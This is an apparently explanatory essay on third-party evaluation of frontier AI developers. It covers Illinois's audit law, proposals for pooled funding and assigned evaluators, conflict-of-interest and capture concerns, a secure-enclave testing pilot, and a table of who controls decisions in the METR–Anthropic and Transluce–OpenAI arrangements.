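Illinois's SB 315 is the strongest American law so far. MINT Research reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and that from January 2028 it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to commission an annual independent audit. The audit covers compliance with the developer's own rules, so a lab could pass by following undemanding ones. The federal FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal.

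Elsewhere, self-assessment is the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, and some allow either. Governments that provide for outside evaluation have mostly borrowed it from bank supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells the firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank's regulator can insist on such reviews without an AI lab's permission, which may be easier than writing a new law about frontier models.

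### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

No law in force routinely takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab. Two proposals would.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the spending figures they used in 2025, from $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10–50 million, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and keep a protected channel for them to report interference.

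The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect a fee from companies that opted in, and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. The opt-in is the weak point, because a lab expecting a bad report has the most reason to stay out, much as the most polluting plants in Gujarat seem to have skipped their audits. Congress could make membership a condition of selling to the government, so that labs that stayed out would at least lose those sales.

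Both plans deal with the first of the six decisions and would leave most of the others unchanged. Anthropic gave METR wide access partly because the two had worked together for a year. A lab would have reason to be more guarded with an unfamiliar evaluator sent by a clearinghouse. Assigned evaluators would therefore need a right to see records, set out in law or in the fund's rules, more than evaluators chosen by the lab do. Without that right, a lab could respond to losing its choice of evaluator by restricting what the evaluator sees.

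### Expertise, security, cost and capture

The most practical objection is the shortage of qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited. Few organisations could assemble such a team today, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would further reduce the number of eligible experts.

How much the pool of qualified evaluators shrinks depends on the conflict-of-interest rule. Suppose twelve people can test for a certain danger, and four of them recently left a lab, each a different one. A ban on all recent lab staff leaves eight people for every evaluation. A ban on evaluating a former employer leaves eleven for each of those four labs. The narrower rule would let a former OpenAI employee evaluate Anthropic, a rival, so readers would still need to know about the old job. Bak-Coleman describes another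 compromise, which American heart specialists use for their clinical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. AI evaluations could similarly let a conflicted expert advise on the tests while somebody else writes the conclusions.

Labs also worry that evaluators will leak secrets, and evaluators worry that a lab will see their test questions and train on them. A pilot by AVERI, Google DeepMind and others in the summer of 2026 addressed both worries. The parties first approved the code that would run. Encrypted questions and an encrypted copy of a small Gemini model then went into a secure enclave, a section of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. Google never saw the questions, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

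MINT Research also reports that the parties couldn't inspect all the code, relied on Google's own services to verify the machine, and tested only a model small enough to fit on a single chip. No score became public. The method protects tests of a finished model, but other things are harder to share. Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and an enclave can't help with interviews or internal messages. For those, labs will have to rely on vetting and confidentiality agreements, as they do with their financial auditors.

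Cost is a weaker objection. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that any one company would have paid under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, based on their 2025 figures. Labs can evidently afford independent evaluation, but under a pooled fund they would no longer choose where the money goes.

The hardest objection to answer is that labs or politicians could capture the body that assigns the evaluators. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, the labs' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would convene the fund's founders, although an independent nonprofit would then run it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would answer to the federal government, but concedes that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.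 The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect companies more than people.

Choosing evaluators by random draw limits the harm a captured selection body can do, because an official who can't pick the evaluator for a particular lab has little to offer that lab. Officials would still decide who gets onto the list, so a captured body would use accreditation to keep out groups with a reputation for harsh reports. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that easier to detect. Some risk would remain, but it has to be weighed against the present system, in which labs choose their own evaluators.

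### METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI

The table shows who controls each of the six decisions in the two arrangements with the most published terms. "Client" means the lab can make the decision alone, and "shared" means the evaluator or its donors control a real part of it. The METR column describes the assessment METR published in November.

| Decision | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
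|---|---|---|
| Who does the work and who pays | Shared: Anthropic chose METR, but donors pay its staff | Shared: OpenAI approves each person sent, but Transluce takes no fee |
| What the evaluator examines | Shared: METR set the question and methods, and Anthropic agreed to host the study | Client: OpenAI assigned the subject and rules on requests to widen it |
| What evidence the evaluator sees | Shared: METR had unusually wide access, but Anthropic could decline requests | Client: OpenAI supplies an agreed set and decides on anything more |
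| Which findings become public | Shared: Anthropic redacts evidence, and METR controls the conclusions | Shared: Transluce can publish refusals, but not findings about internal-only models |
| When each step happens | Shared: publication waited on both METR's work and Anthropic's check for redactions | Client: access ends after six weeks unless OpenAI agrees to more |
| How the company responds | Client | Client: a board committee gets the full report, but it belongs to the client's side |

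Some marks are debatable. Transluce can appeal decisions about scope and evidence to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, so a reader who expects that committee to overrule management might mark those two decisions as shared. In METR's case, payment considered on its own would be marked as a third party's decision, apart from the free tokens.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI leaves any decision in the table wholly to the evaluator or a third party. Anthropic shares more decisions than OpenAI does, but it offered those terms and can withdraw them. When the Illinois law takes effect in 2028, large labs will have to have an outside auditor, but each lab will still hire its own, so every mark in the table could stay the same.
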